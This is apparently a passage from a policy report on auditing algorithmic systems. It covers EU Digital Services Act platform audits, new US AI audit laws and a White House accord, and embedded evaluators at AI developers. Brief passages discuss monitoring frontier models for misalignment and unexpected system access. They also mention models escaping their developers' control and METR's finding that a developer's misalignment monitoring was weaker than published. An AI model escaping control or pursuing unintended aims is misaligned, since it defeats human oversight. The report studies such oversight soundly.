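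Auditors could deal with some of these problems by running simulated accounts for several weeks. But Holznagel read most of the first reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found no broad testing of that kind. EY, for example, said it checked that Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content by inspecting a submission and seeing that a receipt went out.

### Four platforms, three duties

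Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors tested the same duties on four platforms in the first round. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options | EY checked that the options were available and easy to reach | KPMG could not tell whether the options had worked throughout the period |
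| Show no profiled ads to users who are, with reasonable certainty, minors | EY said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures | EY took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age a user states; Meta showed no ads to users it identified as minors | KPMG gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating it, and did not examine how TikTok determines age |
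| Do not target ads using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | EY found that advertisers could not select such data | EY noted that the advertiser was contractually responsible for the data it used | KPMG tested whether TikTok blocks ads that contain forbidden keywords |

EY used different tests for Google and Meta, so the differences cannot be due only to each audit firm's usual methods. The tests also measure different things. A menu can be easy to find and have almost no effect on the feed. An advertiser who cannot select "diabetes" may still reach people with diabetes through their other interests, and none of the three tests of sensitive data would detect that.

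KPMG, the most candid auditor, admitted that it lacked evidence about TikTok's recommendation options, and TikTok did not get a positive conclusion. The other platforms got positive conclusions on evidence that looks no stronger. If this is typical, a platform's result depends partly on how willing its auditor is to admit doubt, but four reports by two firms are too few to establish that. Solarova and colleagues also saw only the public versions, so the missing methods may be in confidential annexes. They favour audits with simulated users, which is their own field.

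Holznagel thinks the problems begin with the audit criteria. For Facebook, EY used the text of each obligation and added "management's definition" of vague terms where one existed. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. The act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook defined this as at least seven violations in a year, and the penalty was a 24-hour block in the country concerned. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook follows its own rule, but not whether the rule complies with the law.

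EY also stated that it expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" at YouTube. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. A reader who sees several positive conclusions about recommendations could easily miss these disclaimers. Using such a report as evidence that a recommender system is safe would be audit washing, even if every conclusion in it were correct.

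### Counting the negative opinions

The most complete count of these audits is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG sells such audits and carried out some of those it counted, so it has an interest in showing that the audits are rigorous and that its clients are improving.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
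| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

At first sight, the overall opinions refute the idea that auditors go easy on the platforms that pay them. But an overall negative is very easy to get. Suppose a platform has 70 obligations, each with a 6 percent chance of a negative conclusion, independent of the rest. The chance of at least one negative is then

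1 − 0.94⁷⁰ ≈ 0.99

and even with a 1 percent chance per obligation it would be about 0.5. Real failures tend to cluster, which lowers these figures somewhat, but a lenient auditor could still give nearly every client a negative overall opinion.

The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative, although the reports are evidently unclear enough that careful readers can disagree about which platforms failed. Zornetta's table of the 2024 reports marks at least one obligation "not compliant" for only eight of the nineteen platforms. Those findings make up about 3 percent of the conclusions reached, compared with 11 percent in KPMG's count. Zornetta probably counts as "partly compliant" some findings that KPMG counts as negative. Her table also shows no failures for Zalando, although her text describes one.

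The fall from 11 to 6 percent may not be entirely due to better compliance either. KPMG's percentages leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so the figures improve if an auditor fails a platform on an obligation one year and reaches no conclusion on it the next. Four platforms were also new in 2025.

In 2025, auditors reached negative conclusions 43 percent of the time on the duty to promptly tell people who reported content what the platform had decided and how to appeal. They did so only 5 percent of the time on the duty to assess systemic risks, such as threats to minors or elections, and 9 percent of the time on the duty to reduce them. No platform failed on recommender systems. The difference seems to arise because auditors give negative conclusions where a deadline or a missing message makes the failure obvious. A less likely explanation is that platforms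 are better at managing risk than at sending notifications.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round on 1 December 2026, when it was still incomplete, so there is no comparable count yet. In one negative conclusion that does concern a serious risk, Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy, but FTI rejected that argument.

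### X replaces its auditor

FTI had also audited X in the first round. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry coalition, the European Contact Group, which advises that in many cases auditors should reach no conclusion on an obligation the Commission is investigating. FTI reached conclusions despite the investigation, and according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, it was the only auditor in that round to give negative conclusions on the risk duties.

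FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but did not produce the assessment. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving more borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, when it could also create risk by keeping harmful posts online.

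X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was still unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the second round of audits. BDO followed the coalition's advice and reached no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating.

FTI was willing to criticise X, but it still missed some problems. It found that X properly submitted its moderation decisions to a public EU database. However, X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, and Zornetta points out that X reported no use of automation in its database entries. FTI also concluded that X gave researchers the access to public data that the act requires. The Commission took the opposite preliminary view, and in December 2025 it fined X for breaches that included failing to provide this access.

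The case shows why it is too vague to call an auditor "independent". At least five things can vary separately:

| Aspect | Rule under the act | What happened at X |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and other ties | The auditor must have no conflict of interest, and must not have sold the platform other services in the past 12 months | Both auditors were outside firms |
| Payment | The platform pays, but the fee cannot depend on the result | X paid both |
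| Appointment | The platform chooses, and can use the same auditor for up to ten years in a row | X replaced FTI after one round |
| Scope | The auditor assesses every obligation that applies | FTI judged duties under investigation; BDO did not |
| Publication | The platform publishes the report, but may redact sensitive information | Both reports are public |

X paid both firms, so payment alone cannot explain why their reports differed. The firms had different views about scope, and X could switch from one to the other because it chose its own auditor. The timing does not prove that X switched for this reason, but BDO's approach was predictable because the coalition had published its advice.

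The publication rule worked much better, because it kept X from hiding the criticism even though X could dismiss the critic. The Commission, however, withheld X's first risk assessment, a related document from 2023, and the EU Ombudswoman has upheld a finding of maladministration over this, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* (2026).

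The change of auditor also made X's record look better. Zornetta counts nine obligations that X failed in 2024, and KPMG counts none in 2025. Some of this may be real progress, since several of the failures were gaps in X's transparency reports, which it could have fixed. But the failures on systemic risk disappeared from the count because BDO did not judge those duties. X still received a negative overall opinion, which KPMG attributes to the number of open investigations. Open investigations also led EY to give Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion.

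### Whether paying clients get softer audits

The argument that audit firms favor the platforms they audit rests on the firms' incentives. A firm wants its client to hire it again next year, and may hope to sell it other services later. Zornetta notes that many of the firms already had business relationships with the platforms they audited. The act's terms are vague, so an auditor can usually find a defensible reading that suits the client. And if a platform can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, firms may become more lenient without being asked. Researchers call the result audit capture.

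The first-round results on the systemic-risk duties, which are the act's most important and also its vaguest, fit this account. Most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process, and recommended clearer policies or more training. Platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. Albert found at least three audits that recommended better rules for deciding when this applies, but none named a feature that the platform should have assessed.

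However, platforms do not usually dismiss auditors who give them bad results. Of the nineteen that had published two rounds of reports by the end of 2025, only X and AliExpress had changed firms. AliExpress went from KPMG to FTI, hardly an obvious choice for a company looking for an easy audit. Pornhub kept FTI after a negative conclusion on protecting minors. Wikipedia's auditor, a small firm called Holistic AI, found no failures at all in 2024, and a year later Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions of any platform. (The auditor gave one opinion per article of the act and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article, which may exaggerate the share.)

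Some auditors paid by the platforms they audited also did demanding work. Deloitte recalculated figures in Zalando's transparency report from the company's internal data and got different numbers. At Booking.com, Deloitte could not reach a conclusion on 30 obligations and failed the company on another 17. EY found that YouTube had missed its own four-day target for sending moderation decisions to the EU database in 14 percent of cases.

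The evidence suggests that auditors readily report a wrong number or a late message but are much more reluctant to say that a platform has misjudged a risk to society. Payment by the platforms may contribute to this reluctance, but the coalition's official reason for withholding conclusions is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them, a fear that a publicly funded auditor could share. During the Commission's consultation on the audit rules, large audit firms objected to having to define the criteria themselves and warned that this could undermine their independence, which suggests that they did not simply want more room to please clients.

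### Possible remedies

Several EU audit regimes require companies to change auditors periodically, and the DSA does so loosely, with a ten-year limit. A shorter limit would make it harder for an auditor and a platform to grow too comfortable with each other. It would not have helped at X, which voluntarily replaced FTI and got a less critical report. A minimum term would have been more useful there, because X would have had to keep FTI for another round. Frequent rotation is also difficult with so few firms. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and a firm cannot audit a platform if it has recently sold that platform other services.

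Taking the choice of auditor away from the platform would address the problem more directly. The Commission could appoint auditors and recover the cost from the platforms, or the EU could set up a publicly funded body, an option that Solarova and colleagues say policymakers have overlooked. The US settlement over Meta's housing advertisements was a compromise in which Meta proposed the reviewer and the government could object. But public auditors would depend on public authorities, which also face pressure. Albert describes the Commission's enforcement as slow and cautious, partly because it expects retaliation from the US government and some technology companies. If the Commission chose and paid the auditors, they might become cautious about the same issues.

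The gaps in scope would be easier to close, since that would not require changing who pays for the audits. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip a duty because the Commission is investigating it. The Commission could say so publicly and promise not to penalise auditors who reach a reasonable conclusion in good faith, even if it later disagrees. This would restore a second opinion on the duties where the Commission already suspects a breach.

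Auditors also need criteria that the platform did not write, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors provide some. Under these, a user's stated age, which was the basis of EY's test at Meta, is not sufficient on its own. Scott and Jahangir found that most platforms now compare their child-protection measures with the guidelines, although the guidelines are not binding. More detailed standards would make reports easier to compare, but Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid ones might not suit different platforms or keep up with changes in their algorithms.

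They also want auditors to use behavioural audits, such as the study of advertising to minors on TikTok, alongside traditional ones. Researchers could run behavioural audits themselves or use them to check a commissioned auditor's conclusions. Obligations such as staffing and complaint handling would still require traditional methods because they do not show up in a feed. Behavioural audits have also been hard to reproduce so far.

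Zornetta proposes a much simpler test, in which auditors would have to compare each platform's transparency report with its entries in the EU database. The database is public, so anyone could repeat the comparison. This check would have exposed the discrepancy over X's 19,828 automated actions, regardless of who appointed the auditor.

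## New duties to be audited and the question of who is qualified

In 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring the companies that train the most powerful AI models to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The same year, California began writing rules for such auditors, Virginia ordered a study of whether to license them, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors by the end of the year. Of these measures, only the Illinois law requires anyone to undergo an audit.

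### Illinois SB 315

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of companies that develop "frontier" AI models, meaning the most capable ones, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. California and New York already had safety laws for these models, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither requires audits.

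The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to retain an auditor annually. These are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first fits the definition, whichever is later.

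The auditor must check whether the developer complied with one section of the act. That section mainly requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, and the risks from models the developer uses only internally.

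The act leaves the content of the framework to the developer. One company could require extra safeguards once a model gives a novice any real help with a biological weapon, while another could wait until the model can guide the novice through the whole process. Both could pass their audits by following their own rules. Holznagel found the same weakness in the audit of Facebook, where the platform's own definition of "frequently" became the criterion. The Illinois act may even reward vagueness, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its framework, and a company that promises less runs less risk of a fine. Publicity provides some check, since a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

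Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the act. The developer can require them to read these materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not expressly mention access to the models, so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on running tests.

The auditor's report must:

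- say whether the developer "substantially complied", and describe and explain any material deviations
- assess the developer's internal controls
- set out the auditor's methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. It must send the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

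Only the attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. From 2027, the act also requires developers to file a disclosure statement, and the emergency management agency can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to file it or to correct false information in it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, far below the EU's 6 percent ceiling for large platforms. A developer can incur a penalty for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, but not simply for getting a bad report. The report could still give the attorney general evidence of a violation.

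### California and Virginia

California's governor signed two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state recognise auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for granting this status and the procedures for revoking it by 1 January 2028. Under the final text, reproduced in the bill tracker GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary.

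An earlier version of the bill would have set up a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One set would have covered compliance with California law, and a more advanced set would have reflected emerging best practice. Under the final law, the agency only has to convene working groups that help identify standards, and report their findings to the legislature. California may therefore have no official criteria for judging AI systems, even though it will have them for judging the auditors.

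Developers have one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore find an audit worth paying for.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must pay a fee, give the agency specified information and display their registration number in advertisements. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

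Oddly, the status that depends on expertise, under SB 813, is optional, while the compulsory register under AB 1405 appears to require information and a fee rather than proof of skill. At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, and warned that a register without them would "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reported. The chamber represents businesses that may one day have to pay for audits, so it had its own reasons to object. But its concern is valid unless the agency uses its regulatory power to tie the register to the criteria it must write for SB 813.

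Who must register under AB 1405 depends on which audits it covers. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts such an audit on behalf of a third party. If AB 1405 uses the same definitions, a journalist who tests a chatbot or a researcher who runs simulated accounts would probably not have to register. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a broader ban, on any unregistered person conducting an AI audit. The coalition, an advocacy group, supported the bill and testified on it. A ban that broad would exclude many of the people who have found harm in deployed systems so far.

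Virginia has only commissioned research. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), or HB 797, orders that legislative commission to evaluate a framework for organisations that check whether AI systems follow best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider licensing. The state allotted $25,000 for the work under an identical companion act, according to the General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026. Any licence would need another law, which the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027.

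Under the state laws, 2027 looks more like a year of preparation for audits, although a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that it would be "the year of the AI audit". Illinois's audit duty begins on the same day that California's criteria for auditors are due, so Illinois developers will probably choose their first auditors before anyone can qualify under those criteria.

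### The White House accord

Audits could start sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Its text, archived online by the American Presidency Project, calls on the companies to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess those controls, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the findings.

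Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that at the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what they agreed:

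| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

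A company can meet the second commitment by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The company must also hire the auditor a month before its own standards are due. Hiring the auditor early could help, since someone with experience testing controls can point out that a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging their own work.

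The White House's description of the controls gives some idea of what the auditors will examine. The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developer intends) and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

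### Which systems need an outside check in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a check, called a conformity assessment, before a high-risk system goes on the market. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, often carries out this check itself.

The act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already needs outside assessment under EU product law. A system is also high-risk if its use is on a list that includes biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts.

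Article 43 of the act determines who does the checking:

| System | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied officially recognised technical standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | An outside body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment | Whoever the product law requires, usually an outside body |

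The outside body is normally a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated after examining its competence and independence. Providers who check their own systems verify that their quality management meets the act's requirements, examine their technical documentation, and confirm that their design process and monitoring match the documentation. A company selling software that ranks job applicants in the EU can do this without outside review, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor for much the same product.

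A provider can decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this judgement and register the system. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so it is harder to abuse than the New York rule that lets employers decide whether their tools are covered.

The act, as adopted in 2024, applied these requirements to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Providers can find the dates that apply to them in the current text of the act.

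### Catastrophic risk and everyday harm

The new measures differ in the harms they address as much as in their legal force.

| Measure | Status | Harm it addresses | Does anyone have to undergo an outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Catastrophic risk | Yes, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law creating a voluntary scheme | AI risks in general | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Depends on which state law the audit concerns | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
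| Virginia HB 797 | Law ordering a study | Personal injury and property damage | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Mainly unsafe behaviour by models | Six companies have promised to hire an auditor |
| EU AI Act | Law | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Only for some high-risk systems, as a check before sale |

The Illinois act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

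Very few of the harms that audits have found in deployed systems could fit this definition. The chatbots that gave wrong answers about US abortion law may affect more than a million people at a time, but each person gets a separate wrong answer. The health algorithm that ranked patients by cost also affected people one at a time, and it was far below the computing threshold. An Illinois auditor could give a developer an excellent report without checking whether its chatbot treats Spanish speakers worse than English speakers.

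A separate law on catastrophes makes sense because outsiders can't wait for one to happen and then measure the harm, and much of the evidence about the risk is inside the companies. The same legislators could also have required audits for everyday harm, but none of the new US measures does. New York City's older audit duty covers only some hiring tools, and the one in the Digital Services Act covers only the largest online platforms.

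These measures leave many systems with no audit duty. In the US, they include software that sets credit limits, screens tenants, calculates benefits or selects patients for extra care. Even in New York, nobody has to test a hiring tool for bias by age or disability. Ordinary discrimination law may still apply to all of these systems, but in most cases it can help only after somebody notices the harm. In the EU, the AI Act covers several of these uses, but mostly by having providers check their own systems.

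California's scheme could eventually help fill the gap, because its definition of an audit includes controls for complying with any state law, and discrimination is illegal under state law. For now, companies can choose whether to hire an auditor to check their lending software for discrimination.

### What "qualified" could mean

Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord requires an outside auditor but doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from more compulsory audits, and her proposed remedies (minimum qualifications, disclosed conflicts and independent quality review) would favour established firms like hers. Her objection can still easily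 be checked against the accord's public text. The California Chamber of Commerce, which would presumably like fewer compulsory audits, made a similar point about the state's register.

Technical skill is the most obvious qualification. An auditor who cannot design a test for a hidden ability has to rely on the developer's tests. Under the Illinois act, an auditing firm must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could hire the experts. The required skill also depends on the harm. Someone who can test whether a model would help build a weapon may know nothing about employment statistics, and neither skill is enough to recognise a misleading answer about disability benefits.

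*Assurance training* covers how to plan an audit, decide how much evidence is enough, document it and state a conclusion no stronger than the evidence allows. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar from financial auditing. Accountants have such standards for company accounts and general ones for other subjects, but these do not specify how to judge whether a safeguard against bioweapons works. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a Chicago Tribune column, says the law "describes a profession that does not exist". This is a little unfair, since people have been doing parts of the job for years, but they don't belong to one profession and they disagree about what a good audit looks like. Assurance training did not solve this problem in the audits of large platforms, where accounting firms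 gave positive conclusions about recommender systems but no opinion on the algorithms.

Desai argues that an audit needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already try to combine the two in one product. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants report on a company's controls over matters such as security, with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The certification includes technical tests that testers repeat every quarter, which suits systems that change after release much better than an annual visit. But a customer should still ask which harms the tests cover, because an agent can be secure and reliable while treating some groups worse than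 others.

*Accreditation* means that another organisation has examined the auditor. The EU's notified bodies and California's planned designation both work roughly this way. Accreditation saves each client or regulator from having to investigate an auditor's competence, but the accreditor needs a standard to measure auditors against. If there is no agreed way to audit an AI system, an accreditor can confirm that a firm has experienced staff, a conflict-of-interest policy and orderly records, but not that its conclusions are right.

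The new laws spell out *freedom from conflicts* more clearly than any other qualification, but they leave gaps. Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and neither Illinois nor California lets the auditor's fee depend on the result. The Illinois act does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, or require the developer to change auditors after some years. California bars registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from working for the client for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the final law does not mention this. Accountants who already answer to the state's accountancy board can be exempt from some of the independence rules.

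The Transparency Coalition suggests that reputation will help keep AI auditors honest, as it does in accounting. Its example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came to light. But Andersen approved those accounts even though it had trained, licensed staff and a reputation to protect. It was also earning large consulting fees from Enron. An AI auditor with perfect credentials could have the same conflict of interest if the law allows it to sell other services to the developer.

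### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the companies that signed the accord have instead tried having outside evaluators work inside the company for an extended period. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members from the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a bank cannot choose to remove its examiners.

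In November 2026, OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over the text | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

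Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Readers therefore learn little from the label "embedded" unless they also know what access and publication rights the evaluator had.

METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, also published in October 2026, shows what an outsider can learn from confidential material. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker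 than the public evidence suggested.

An auditor checking for compliance could easily have missed this, because Anthropic would have met a requirement to publish a risk assessment and explain its reasoning. METR instead asked whether the reasoning supported the conclusion, which takes technical knowledge and a willingness to disagree with the company being audited. METR also said it was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

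Readers still see only what the company allows to be published. In November METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be sensible, but outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusion. The Illinois act will allow similar redactions when its first audit reports appear.

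## Why audits have been ad hoc

People who call AI auditing ad hoc usually mean that auditors pick their targets by chance, methods differ between audits, nobody can compare the results, and a bad result has no fixed consequence. A system of audits can have only some of these faults. New York City's hiring audits, for instance, all use the same formula, but an employer whose tool does badly doesn't have to change anything.

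The best evidence comes from two studies of auditors. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, listed 438 people at 189 organisations who were involved in AI auditing to some degree, interviewed leading figures among them, and received 152 replies to a survey. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit, and as few as 43 of those answered some questions. Ojewale and colleagues held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners, found mostly through their own contacts, from 24 organisations, including technology companies, newsrooms, universities and government agencies. Participants in both studies were mostly from North America and Europe. The survey had one reply each from auditors in Africa, Asia and South America.

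### How well the description fits

Neither study measured how auditors choose their targets. Internal and commissioned auditors examine what their employer or client asks them to examine, and Birhane and colleagues write that outside auditors follow the needs and concerns of the people they serve. The choice is therefore not purely by chance, but outside auditors often don't know where AI systems are in use and depend on what they happen to hear. One head of internal audit told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that finding reports of harm meant searching for what people were saying and relying on activists to speak up. Of 46 auditors, 35 percent either did not know about harm reporting or left it out of their audits, and another 30 percent considered such reports but did not treat them as critical.

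The claim about methods is partly right, since only 7 percent of auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools (about three people, if as many answered this question as similar ones). But the tests varied less than this suggests. More than 70 percent checked whether the training data suited the model, whether it was representative, whether it was biased, and how accurate the system was for different groups. Most auditors seem to have combined familiar tests in their own way. They differed more on non-statistical matters. For example, about half looked at whether people could report a harm or appeal a decision.

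The strongest evidence concerns the difficulty of comparing audit results. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Only seven linked to any documentation, and only four linked to results. Some auditors may have published work without supplying a link, but several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing theirs. Ojewale and colleagues found no public registry of audit reports.

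Eighty percent of auditors had recommended at least one change that nobody made. That includes any auditor who had fifty recommendations accepted and one rejected, so the figure doesn't show how often recommendations are ignored. Stronger evidence of poor follow-through is that 28 of 43 auditors said they needed, but did not have, a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time.

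Both studies predate the EU's first platform audits, and the survey also predates New York's hiring audits. The laws requiring these audits have changed some of this, but only for the systems they cover.

| | Auditors surveyed in 2022 | Audits under newer laws |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Chosen by the auditor, employer or client | Set by law for New York hiring tools and the EU's largest platforms |
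| Methods | 7% used a standardised framework | One formula in New York; different tests of the same duty in the EU |
| Results | 4 of 43 linked to any | Published in both places, but still hard to compare |
| Consequences | 28 of 43 had no commitment to fix problems | None for a low ratio in New York; EU platforms must respond but can reject the advice |

Outside audits have changed less. In their TikTok study, Solarova and colleagues describe behavioural audits as still at an early stage. In their comparison of platform audits, they say the variety of approaches may mean the profession is still developing its standards.

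### Nobody has a full list of systems

An auditor with a full list of deployed systems could start with the riskiest, or draw a random sample to estimate how common a fault is. Without such a list, auditors tend to examine systems that have already attracted attention, and cannot tell whether those systems are typical.

New York City has been trying to list the AI tools its agencies use. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city governed its use of AI from 2019 to 2022, based on a sample of agencies that included the police and child welfare services. The audit described "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". A follow-up in August 2026 concluded that the city had only partly carried out each of the audit's three recommendations. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city still has no complete inventory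 of the tools and no formal process for handling the public's concerns about them. It relies on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary. Smart Cities Dive adds that there is still no consensus on what counts as AI, so it is hard for agencies to know what to report.

The city council has ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse these tools and set up a complaints process. The office was due by June 2026, but by the end of August the city had budgeted for six positions and announced little else. The New York State Comptroller predicted in April 2025 that the state's own AI inventory would miss some uses, partly because agencies had no training in identifying them. News From The States has since reported gaps in the inventory.

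Auditors can still draw a random sample from an incomplete list. A city law requires agencies to report each year on algorithms that make or support decisions affecting the public, and Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) counts 86 tools at 19 agencies in the report for 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. Agencies may be using more tools, reporting them more fully, or both. Suppose auditors drew 20 of the 86 at random and found a serious fault in five. They could estimate that about a quarter of the listed tools had such a fault, with a range of uncertainty from roughly 10 to 45 percent. If they looked only at five tools that people had complained about, they could not estimate how common the fault was.

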